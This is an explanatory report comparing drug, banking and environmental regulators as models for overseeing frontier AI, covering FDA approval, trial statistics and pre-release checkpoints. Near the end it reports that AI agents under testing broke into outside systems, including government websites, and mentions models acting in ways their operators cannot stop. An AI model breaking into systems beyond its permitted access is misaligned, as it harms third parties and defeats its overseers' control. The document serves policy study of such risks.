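# Drug, banking and environmental regulators as models for a regulator of advanced AI

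## Three kinds of regulator and why AI is compared with them

Governments that want to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, keep looking to three older kinds of agency as examples: those that approve medicines, those that run monetary policy and supervise banks, and those that limit pollution. A handful of companies make frontier models. Before its 2023 AI summit, the British government asked six of these companies for their safety policies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta). Most frontier developers are American, so the comparison is mostly with US agencies.

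A regulator of frontier models would have to deal with several harms. A model can give users practical help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can also pursue a task in ways its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. Millions of people may rely on the same model, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

### What a regulatory agency does

A legislature cannot write every technical rule itself, so it passes a law that hands part of the work to a specialised body. A database project described on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, sorts US statutes by whether they direct an agency to carry out a precise task or give it broad authority and leave the detail open. Broad authority is attractive for a technology that changes within months, but it also moves more of the decision away from elected representatives.

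A regulatory agency writes rules, checks whether firms comply and punishes those that do not. The Federal Reserve's *The Fed Explained* (2021) describes how this works in US banking. After Congress passes a law, the Federal Reserve Board drafts rules to carry it out, invites public comment, and issues final rules with its reasons. It then publishes its examination procedures, and examiners visit the banks or review their records off-site. Writing the rules is regulation in the strict sense, while monitoring and examining banks is called supervision. Penalties range from fines to orders that halt a practice or remove an executive.

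Agencies differ in when they can act. Some can keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. Others can act only after release, when there is evidence of harm, by imposing fines or by seizing or recalling the product. Requiring proof of safety before release prevents injuries, but it delays useful products and demands evidence that may not exist until people use them. Products reach the market sooner when the agency acts only after release, but people are hurt before it intervenes. American drug law began requiring proof of safety before release in 1938, after a mass poisoning.

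### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and may not sell it until a regulator has reviewed the tests and approved it. Under the earlier Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could legally sell an untested and poisonous medicine. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments.

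More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). The FDA put nearly its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and, with state and local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the product only for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

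According to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, a bill to replace the 1906 law had by then sat in Congress for five years, and the deaths led Congress to pass it. The new law required proof that new drugs were safe before their release. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the FDA, which had mostly confiscated adulterated drugs, came to oversee the evaluation of new ones.

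A manufacturer could still start selling a new drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. Thalidomide showed how much then depended on one official. It was a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, and it caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused the American application because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. The company had already given the drug to 1,200 American physicians, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of American patients at about 20,000, in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. Congress passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. Since then, a firm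 has had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and to show through controlled trials that the drug is effective as well as safe.

The European Union set up the European Medicines Agency in 1995. The agency assesses the science and coordinates the national medicines agencies without replacing them, but the European Commission makes the final decision, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The FDA both assesses the science and makes the final decision.

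### Money and banks

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States, and two of its jobs come up in debates on AI. One is monetary policy, which means setting interest rates to steer inflation and employment. A committee of the seven governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents sets rates for the whole economy. The other is prudential supervision, which means continuing oversight of whether a bank is sound, as distinct from approval of its products. Examiners at the Reserve Banks do this firm by firm (the Fed oversaw 3,413 bank holding companies at the end of 2020), and other federal and state agencies share the work. Someone who calls for "a Fed for AI" may mean either job, though the two have little in common.

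Congress founded the Federal Reserve in 1913 to be a lender that could stop a panic, not to conduct monetary policy in today's sense. In October 1907, two speculators tried and failed to corner a copper company's stock, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money from banks linked to them. The New York Clearing House, a private association of banks, vouched for its troubled members and lent to them, but it refused to help the Knickerbocker Trust, a deposit-taking company outside the association. The financier J.P. Morgan had a banker inspect Knickerbocker's books, but the banker could not determine in the time available whether it was solvent. Knickerbocker suspended operations on 22 October, after depositors had withdrawn nearly $8 million. That day the annual rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers jumped from 9.5% to 70%, and two days later it reached 100%. *The Panic of 1907* (Moen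 and Tallman, 2015), which recounts these events, puts the fall in industrial output in 1908 at 17%.

Humpage (2023), in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure*, treats the panic as only the immediate cause of the Fed's creation. He finds deeper causes in changes in banking that made sudden demands for cash more dangerous, and in distrust between small country banks and Wall Street. The remedy, twelve regional banks under a central board, reflected that distrust. At first each regional bank was to set its own lending rate. Amendments in 1933 and 1935 created the national committee that now makes monetary policy, some twenty years after the Fed was founded.

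### Pollution and chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits what industry may release into air and water, issues permits, and can suspend or cancel the registration of a dangerous pesticide. A series of events, rather than a single disaster, led to its creation. *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson's book on pesticide poisoning, turned a scientific worry into a political one. In January 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara in California, and in June the Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire. The river had reportedly burned at least seven times in the century, but by 1969 the public was paying more attention. According to Power Magazine, the 1969 fire became famous through an article in *TIME*, which ran a photograph of a larger fire from 1952.

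The EPA also had a different legal origin from the FDA's new powers. President Nixon created the agency through a reorganisation plan, which he sent to Congress in July 1970, and it opened that December. The EPA's *The Guardian* (1992) lists the offices it absorbed, including the health department's air pollution office and the agriculture department's pesticide work. According to an EPA retrospective, the agency took in 15 programmes from five agencies, with 5,800 employees and a budget of $1.4 billion. A government can therefore build a regulator largely from staff it already employs, though Congressman John Dingell asked at the time why the plan left out the environmental work of several other departments.

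Its nearest European counterpart for chemicals, the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki, administers a 2007 law that requires firms to register safety data on the substances they manufacture or import. Industry must therefore produce the evidence. Other bodies set limits on factory emissions.

In each of these histories, reformers were at work well before the event that gave them their chance. The drug bill was already five years old in 1938. Senator Estes Kefauver opened his hearings on drug prices and advertising in 1959, before thalidomide became a scandal. In January 1906 the banker Jacob Schiff predicted a panic that would make earlier ones "look like child's play". Federal water pollution law dated from 1948. Much of the present work on AI regulators is similarly meant to have a design ready before a disaster, or preferably to put it in place before anyone dies.

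### The search for precedents

Each kind of regulator handles problems somewhat like those AI poses. A frontier developer, like a drug company, releases a product whose effects nobody fully knows until people use it. Like a large bank, it is one of a few firms whose failures could hurt people who never dealt with it, and outsiders cannot judge its condition without access to its records. As with pollution, the public may bear the damage, and scientists have not settled how much damage to expect. Such resemblances are easy to find, however, and researchers had mostly picked their cases by intuition.

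Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to do better. Working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they searched all US federal agencies for which they could find data and scored them on five variables:

- *Intensity* is the number of binding words, such as "shall" and "must", in an agency's part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US rules.
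- *Expertise* is the share of an agency's employees who hold a doctorate.
- *Enforcement* covers penalties against powerful companies. The researchers took each agency's 1,000 largest fines since 2000, kept those against firms now in the S&P 500 share index, and combined their total value with the number above $30 million and the number above 0.1% of the firm's market value.
- *Risk assessment* is a count, again in the Code, of 23 main terms and their variants, such as "risk analysis".
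- *Uncertainty* is a similar count of 24 terms, such as "sensitivity analysis" and "Monte Carlo".

To combine variables as different as fines and word counts, they rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, using (x − min) / (max − min), where x is the agency's figure and min and max are the lowest and highest figures for any agency. They then averaged each agency's rescaled scores and ranked the agencies by that average. The table gives percentiles, so 97 means an agency scored above roughly 97% of the others.

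| Variable | EPA | Federal Reserve | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 100 | 93 | 98 |
| Expertise | 96 | 99 | no data |
| Enforcement | 98 | 86 | 90 |
| Risk assessment | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| Uncertainty | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Overall | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The three agencies' combined scores differ much more than their percentiles in the overall row, which show only rank. Scaled so that the top agency gets 1, the scores are 1 for the EPA and 0.54 for the Fed. The same calculation applied to the published counts gives the FDA about 0.18. All three are far above the average agency, which scores 0.03.

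Some of these numbers depend on vocabulary. The risk-assessment list includes "risk-weigh", and bank capital rules use the term often because they tell banks to multiply each asset by a "risk weight". The Fed's capital rule accounts for 542 of its 1,165 hits, and two other banking agencies that issue nearly the same rule come second and third. This probably inflates the bank regulators' scores. The FDA has the opposite problem. Its rules contain none of the uncertainty terms, so it scores zero, although two of the five regulatory experts whom Anderson-Samways and colleagues interviewed named it as an agency that handles uncertainty well. The fines data also leave out its main enforcement tool, since the FDA generally makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. Its highest-scoring regulation concerns food labels, so that score is weak evidence about drug approval.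 Monetary policy hardly enters the comparison, because the Fed does not set interest rates by writing them into the Code.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limitations. They note that a rule on locomotive horns at level crossings ranks among the highest in the Code, and that the words in regulations may be a poor guide to what an agency does day to day. They also tried to measure a sixth variable, attention to tail risks (harms that are unlikely but very severe), which is the variable closest to the worst fears about AI. They discarded the counts because expert raters agreed no better than chance on which terms belonged in the list. Two of the five interviewees thought that no US agency explicitly tries to deal with such risks. One expert called the EPA "just the best at risk regulation, period", but the researchers offer the ranking as a way to choose cases for study and do not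 endorse any agency as a model.

### When a comparison is sound

An agency with a high score is worth studying, but the score does not show whether any of its procedures would work for AI. Each procedure has to be assessed separately, because each depends on certain conditions to work. A borrowed procedure must depend on conditions that also hold for AI. It should also have worked in its original field, and a long rulebook or a large total of fines does not show that it did.

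Moen and Tallman's comparison of the crises of 1907 and 2008 is a good example of an analogy that meets this standard. The first crisis involved copper shares and the second mortgage securities, but Moen and Tallman compare the mechanism. In both, the trouble began at institutions that depended on money their lenders could withdraw at short notice and that had no direct access to the lender of last resort. These were trust companies outside the Clearing House in 1907 and investment banks outside the Fed in 2008. Moen and Tallman also note a limit to the analogy. Knickerbocker reopened within months, with $2.4 million of new capital, whereas the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed outright and its customers waited nearly six years for their money.

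The same test can give different results for a single power, such as recall. The FDA's 1937 recall succeeded because the elixir was a physical stock of known size, shipping records and sales slips showed where most of it had gone, and the agency had 239 people to track it down. If an AI regulator had the power of recall, conditions would be better than they were for the elixir when a model ran only on its developer's own computers, since the company could cut off every user within minutes. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone could have a copy, no sales slips would show who did, and an inspector who found one copy could not know how many remained.

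## How a drug is approved before sale

Approval regulation avoids having to track down a product already in use, as a recall requires, because nobody outside the trials has it until the regulator has seen the evidence. For example, a company that has tested a new pill for high blood pressure in the laboratory and on animals needs the FDA's agreement to try it on people, years before it hopes to sell it.

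### From the first volunteer to the label

The company files an Investigational New Drug application with its animal results, manufacturing details, any earlier human data and a plan for the trial. According to *Step 3* of the FDA's public guide to drug development, a team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. The team can impose a "clinical hold" if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, if the investigators lack qualifications, or if the application leaves out too much about the risks. Holds are rare. More often the FDA sends comments, and the company keeps wide freedom over the trial's design.

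Human testing then runs through three phases, which eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, the current federal regulation, allows to overlap.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and early signs of benefit, and plan Phase 3 |
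| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Establish whether the drug helps, and collect most of the safety data |

The FDA puts the share of drugs that move on at about 70% after Phase 1, 33% after Phase 2 and 25–30% after Phase 3. Before Phase 3, the company and FDA staff agree on an "end point", the outcome that will count as success. For this pill it might be lower blood pressure. That is a surrogate for what patients care about, which is avoiding strokes and heart attacks, but a trial can measure it in months. (Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts less certain surrogates for serious diseases.)

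If the results are good, the company submits a New Drug Application with reports on all its studies, including any it ran abroad, and a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers then examine the drug's safety and effectiveness in the proposed use, the wording of the label, and whether the factory can make the drug to a consistent quality.

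The review takes 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Each specialist reviews one part of the application, and a supervisor in the same discipline checks the work. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. If the evidence leaves hard questions, the FDA may call an advisory committee of outside experts, which includes a patient representative and hears public comments. The committee votes, but the FDA need not follow its advice, according to Business Insider. A senior official makes the decision.

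If the FDA refuses approval, it sends the company a "complete response letter". The company can then answer the FDA's questions from existing data, run another trial, appeal or give up. If the official approves the pill, the agency and the company agree on the final label, which describes the approved use, the doses, the risks and the evidence. Doctors may prescribe the pill for other conditions, but the company may not promote it for them.

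### How much evidence is enough

The statute requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations that the drug has its claimed effect. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, so that natural recovery is not mistaken for an effect of the drug. The company must also show that the drug is safe when used as labeled. Every effective drug has side effects, so in practice reviewers weigh harm against benefit and accept far worse side effects in a cancer drug than in a sleeping pill.

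For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful trials. The usual statistical threshold has a 5% error rate, split evenly between false signs of benefit and false signs of harm, so a useless drug will appear beneficial by luck in about 1 trial in 40. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600.

Since 1997 the law has also allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or results from similar drugs. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for biological products, and Marty Makary, then its commissioner, made this the normal route in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that this changed the agency's policy but not the statute. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued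 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies was already one from 2017.

Former senior officials were worried about how the FDA had developed and announced the single-trial policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). A later commissioner could reverse it without Congress. By December 2026, the FDA was under an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

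### Compulsory tests joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the FDA's power comes from requiring both tests and permission to enter the market, which many other laws require separately. An agency that must base its decision on a trial has good reason to specify how firms run it and to check that they did so. Firms are likewise motivated to comply, since a badly run trial can shut them out of the market.

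Carpenter and Ezell describe two ways that the approval process affects firms. First, firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably demands more evidence than they would demand of themselves. Most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments, not the review. Second, firms have a reason to behave well, because a good reputation with the FDA can make approval quicker and more likely. Even a rich company depends on future approvals, since patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones. A company that misleads its reviewers must face them again with its next drug, whereas it pays a fine only once.

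Companies' record after approval supports the argument. The FDA often approves a drug on the company's promise to study it further. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of such commitments for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85, even though the tests were compulsory, and they were already selling the drugs.

The veto deters companies from submitting bad drugs only if they expect to lose money by trying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) models a trial as a bet that the company pays to make, and argues that a loose standard encourages companies to test unpromising drugs. Suppose the final trials cost $50 million in total. A useless drug that must pass two of them has a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval, so testing it is profitable on average only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*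 (2023) uses the same cost and finds the two-trial standard too weak for drugs that earn $100 billion or more, but very few do. If only one trial is required and the total cost stays the same, the break-even point drops to $2 billion, and many drugs earn more than that. The new default is less risky than this calculation suggests, because the company must also supply confirmatory evidence, but the protection this adds depends heavily on the quality of that evidence.

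Carpenter helped to develop the formal theory behind these claims. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a 2007 paper by Carpenter and Ting, models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can pay for up to two public tests, and at each stage it may apply for approval, test again or withdraw. The regulator sets a higher bar than the firm would. A promising product clears it after one success, while a less promising one needs two. Firms with the best products therefore tend to apply early, and the rest keep testing or drop out. The regulator learns from the results and from the firm's willingness to pay for them. It can deter firms with the worst products, but it cannot reliably tell products just below the bar from those just above it.

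In the model, if a firm keeps testing a drug even though testing is expensive for it, the regulator takes this as a sign of confidence and is more willing to approve the drug. The model therefore predicts that mistaken approvals after long development will be more common among smaller firms, for which testing costs more. After short development, it predicts the opposite. Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on 1,071 drugs, of which 6.1% had later been withdrawn for safety reasons in at least one highly developed country. Among larger firms whose drugs had long development times, the drugs of the more experienced firms did have fewer withdrawals. The evidence for the reverse pattern after short development was mixed.

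Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask how high the bar should be and who should control it. Call q the probability, on the evidence so far, that a drug is good. If approving a good drug brings patients a gain G and approving a bad one a loss L, approval breaks even when qG = (1 − q)L, that is, at q = L / (G + L). If a bad drug does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the break-even point is 0.75. The company earns the same from either kind of drug. It pays for the research, whose results are public, and abandons the drug when success looks too unlikely to justify the next expense. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they match loosely to periods of American history:

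- *The company controls the timing,* as in the early twentieth century. It stops research at exactly 0.75 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it request. Patients accept, though on average they gain nothing.
- *The regulator can always ask for more,* as after 1938. It does not pay for the research, so it keeps asking. Companies see a higher bar and give up sooner on drugs with disappointing early results, some of which are good.
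- *The regulator commits to a bar in advance,* as after 1962. It chooses a lower bar than in the previous case, to keep companies from giving up, and both sides are better off.

If research were free and instant, the third arrangement would produce no errors. But real trials are slow and expensive, so companies abandon too many good drugs under every arrangement, and they abandon more when the regulator has more power. Once research costs or delays are large enough, society does best under the first arrangement, even though more bad drugs get through.

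That conclusion depends on a regulator that counts only patients' interests. If the regulator also counts the cost of research, and the drug's price is high, a stricter standard can be the best policy because it stops companies from running wasteful trials. The case for announcing the standard in advance is more robust than the case for any particular level of strictness. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) addresses early abandonment differently, by having the regulator pay part of the cost of a trial that runs in stages.

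### Knowledge that firms would not have produced

These models assume that trials produce information, but much of that information did not exist until a regulator demanded it. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, builds on her argument in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It counts producing information as an achievement of the FDA in its own right, in addition to keeping dangerous drugs off the market.

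A company that can sell a drug without a trial has little reason to pay for one. A trial costs millions, may show that the drug is useless, and may help competitors if the results become public. When sales depend on a trial, the company pays for it, and the demand for trials supports a profession of people who know how to design and criticise them. The FDA also analyses the companies' data itself and sometimes reaches different conclusions. A 2007 law required it to publish the analysis behind its approvals and required companies to release some of their own data. Doctors and insurers can then refuse a drug that the FDA has approved, which AI Now considers an important second safeguard.

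The law requires evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe, so the trials also measure benefit. AI Now thinks AI policy has neglected benefits, which must be measured before they can be weighed against a product's harms. However, Kaplan found that trial results took longer on average to become public than the one year the law allows, and Carpenter and Ezell note that many pivotal trials go unreported. AI Now concedes that the cost of approval hinders competition between firms.

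### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Even a perfectly run trial can miss a rare harm, and a short calculation shows how rare. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it, and each patient's risk is independent of the others'. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, so the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set that chance at 5%:

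(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n people take a drug and none suffers a given harm, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". For 3,000 patients the limit is 1 in 1,000, and rarer harms can easily be missed. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a group that size, but it would injure about 100 people if a million took the drug.

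Phase 3 trials usually do worse than this. Only patients who receive the drug count towards n, so a trial of 3,000 that gives half of them a placebo can rule out only harms more common than 1 in 500. With 300 people on the drug, the limit is 1 in 100. The rule also works only if doctors recognise the harm when they see it. Liver failure stands out in a healthy young volunteer, but elderly patients also have heart attacks without the drug, so only a comparison group can show that the drug causes more of them.

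The arthritis painkiller Vioxx had been approved, but its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial in patients with colon polyps found twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking it as in the control group. Carpenter and Ting report an FDA epidemiologist's contested estimate that the drug had by then caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Approval therefore needs to be followed by monitoring after release, including doctors' reports of suspected harm.

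### Devices that resemble earlier devices

The FDA requires trials on this scale for only some of the products it regulates. It sorts medical devices by risk under a 1976 law. Class I covers simple products such as bandages and tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers products of moderate risk, such as powered wheelchairs. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as replacement heart valves. Class III devices generally need full approval with clinical evidence.

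Most Class II devices that need review reach the market by a shorter route, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory measurements are often enough, without a trial in patients. A device of low or moderate risk that has no suitable predicate can take a separate route, called De Novo.

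The shortcut avoids much repeated testing when a manufacturer changes the handle on a surgical clamp. It works less well when small changes add up, because each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, and the last device in the chain may have little in common with the first.

Well over 90% of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised came through 510(k). Most of them help doctors read medical images. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger found in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023) that more than a third of the devices they studied were cleared by direct comparison with a device that had no AI. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published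 clinical validation for 226 (43%) and randomised trials for only 22.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. A recall can mean a software correction and need not involve an injured patient, so these figures do not prove that the devices did much harm. They do suggest that some makers discovered faults only after hospitals had started using the devices, when a clinical test could have found them earlier. The FDA had the power to refuse authorisation, but it did not require a demanding test for most of these products.

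### The price of waiting

A demanding test takes time, and people can die while they wait for a good drug. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss to consumers. About 40 new drugs a year came onto the American market before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them. He found little compensating gain from fewer useless drugs, judging mainly by whether doctors kept buying new drugs after trying them. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

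William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain. Among new drugs introduced from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics of the FDA called this gap the "drug lag". Their favourite example was beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached American patients late. Wardell estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find the claim plausible but note that it was not based on a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication.

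Peltzman relied on doctors' buying habits, which are a poor test of whether a drug works. That is why controlled trials are used. Some of the lost drugs would also have been ineffective, judging by those already on sale. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels re-examine the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled on more than 3,200 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective.

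The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States between the early and late 1960s. It also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no equivalent law at the start of the period. If Britain is a fair guide to what would have happened in the United States anyway, regulation roughly halved American research productivity, which is a large effect but smaller than Peltzman's raw numbers suggest.

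Much of the delay in FDA reviews came from a shortage of staff rather than the standard of evidence, and hiring more reviewers shortened it. Before 1992, the FDA took 21 to 29 months on average to reach a decision (Pharmacy Times, 2025). A law passed that year charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the median review took 322 days at the FDA and 366 at the European Medicines Agency.

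The evidence is less settled on whether faster reviews make approved drugs less safe. Carpenter and Ting found that shorter reviews were associated with fewer mistaken approvals, though only two of their four estimates were statistically significant, and better detection of hazards over the same years could explain the result. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The two findings can both be true, because hiring more reviewers is a different way to speed up reviews than rushing reviewers to meet a deadline.

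Review now takes less than a year, while the trials before it take several. Any further large saving of time has to come from fewer trials, or shorter and smaller ones, as with the one-trial default of 2026. Patients would get good drugs sooner, but rare harms would be harder to rule out. By the rule of three, if no one who takes a drug before approval is seriously harmed, halving the number of people who take it doubles the rate of serious harm that cannot be excluded.

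## Approval before release for AI models

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that drug approval depends on. A regulator must be able to identify the product and the firms responsible for it. It needs tests that measure the harm, and it must be able to see whether firms run them. It must be hard for firms to develop and sell a product in secret, and there must be few enough firms for the regulator to watch. In 2024 they judged that frontier AI did not yet meet all these conditions, but thought better tests or new laws could change that.

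### A product that keeps changing

The molecule that the FDA approves does not change afterwards. The trial results therefore apply to the pills sold in pharmacies, and the agency can pool the experience of thousands of patients. The law helped to make the drug a convenient unit to regulate by defining categories such as the "investigational new drug".

A frontier model may change many times after release. Its developer can retrain it, rewrite the standing instructions it receives with every request, or connect it to new tools such as a web browser. Customers can fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. Any of these changes can add an ability or weaken a safeguard, and there is no settled rule for when the result counts as a new product. Requiring approval for every change would make the review endless, but requiring it only for the initial release would soon leave the approval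 covering a version no longer in use.

Device law offers a compromise by comparing a changed product with its predecessor. The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would use a similar test for disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have to publish a report on risks and safeguards whenever they deployed a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". An approval law would need to define "substantial" by what the changed model can do, because a little fine-tuning can matter more than a long retraining. It would also need to compare each version with the last one the regulator fully tested. Otherwise a series of small updates could produce a model very different from anything the regulator had examined, as can happen with successive medical devices.

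The law must also separate frontier models from other models, usually by the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Now Institute criticised the threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in the 2023 White House executive order on AI. The threshold was just above the amount used to train the largest model then in use, so it exempted every existing system. Computation is an easily measured proxy for how dangerous a model is, but a more efficient training method can produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

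*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) instead defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition keeps up with progress, but it stops covering an older model when better ones appear, even though that model is as dangerous as before.

Courts may make the final decision on such definitions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. AI Now therefore advises Congress to give any AI agency explicit power to interpret the terms in its statute.

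### Developers and the companies that build on their models

Frontier AI meets the condition of having few, identifiable firms at least as well as medicine does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work only in an industry with few firms. The rising cost of training limits the number of frontier developers, but cheaper methods and improvements made after training could let more firms in.

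It is harder to decide how to treat the many companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may add safeguards or remove existing ones, so their choices affect the risk, but they usually have less expertise than the developer and cannot examine the model's inner workings. In medicine, licensed doctors decide who takes an approved drug, and patients can sue those who prescribe carelessly. The equivalent institutions for AI are at an early stage.

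In a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed that developers of general models should have to satisfy a regulator before release, as should companies that build high-risk applications on those models. AI Now describes a broader version of this approach, in which each group of companies in the supply chain has duties suited to its role. The two alternatives it lists are sorting systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, and regulating whatever a company sells.

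AI Now adds that a checkpoint gives a regulator power only if companies cannot do business without passing it, as is the case for drug companies. The existing checkpoints for AI are haphazard. A cloud service needs certification to hold federal data, for example, but most AI products need no similar certification. Each possible place for a new checkpoint would leave something out.

| Checkpoint | What the regulator could prevent | What it could miss |
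|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The creation of a model that someone could steal or misuse | Abilities that nobody can test until the model exists |
| Before the developer's own use | Harm from an unreleased model at work inside the company | Uses that outside customers will find |
| Before public release | Access to a model that fails its tests | Later changes by the developer or its customers |
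| Before a high-risk application | Unsafe use in a hospital or a power grid, for example | Misuse of the general model elsewhere |

### Models at work before release

Approval before release suits drugs because a drug that never reaches the market sits on a shelf, and few people have a reason to steal it. An unreleased AI model is a greater risk because thieves can copy its weights and its developer can use it to write software or do research long before any customer has access. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed new cases in which AI agents being tested broke into outside systems, including government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

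That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that independent evaluators should examine models before both internal and external deployment. Some members of Congress also want to know to what extent AI is building its successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, investigate this.

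The FDA's 30-day review before a drug's first human trial is a partial precedent for AI regulation. A regulator could require early test results and a containment plan before a developer lets a new model act on the developer's own systems. This review would have to be fast and rely on limited evidence, but first human trials of drugs also begin with limited evidence.

### Thirty million clean trials

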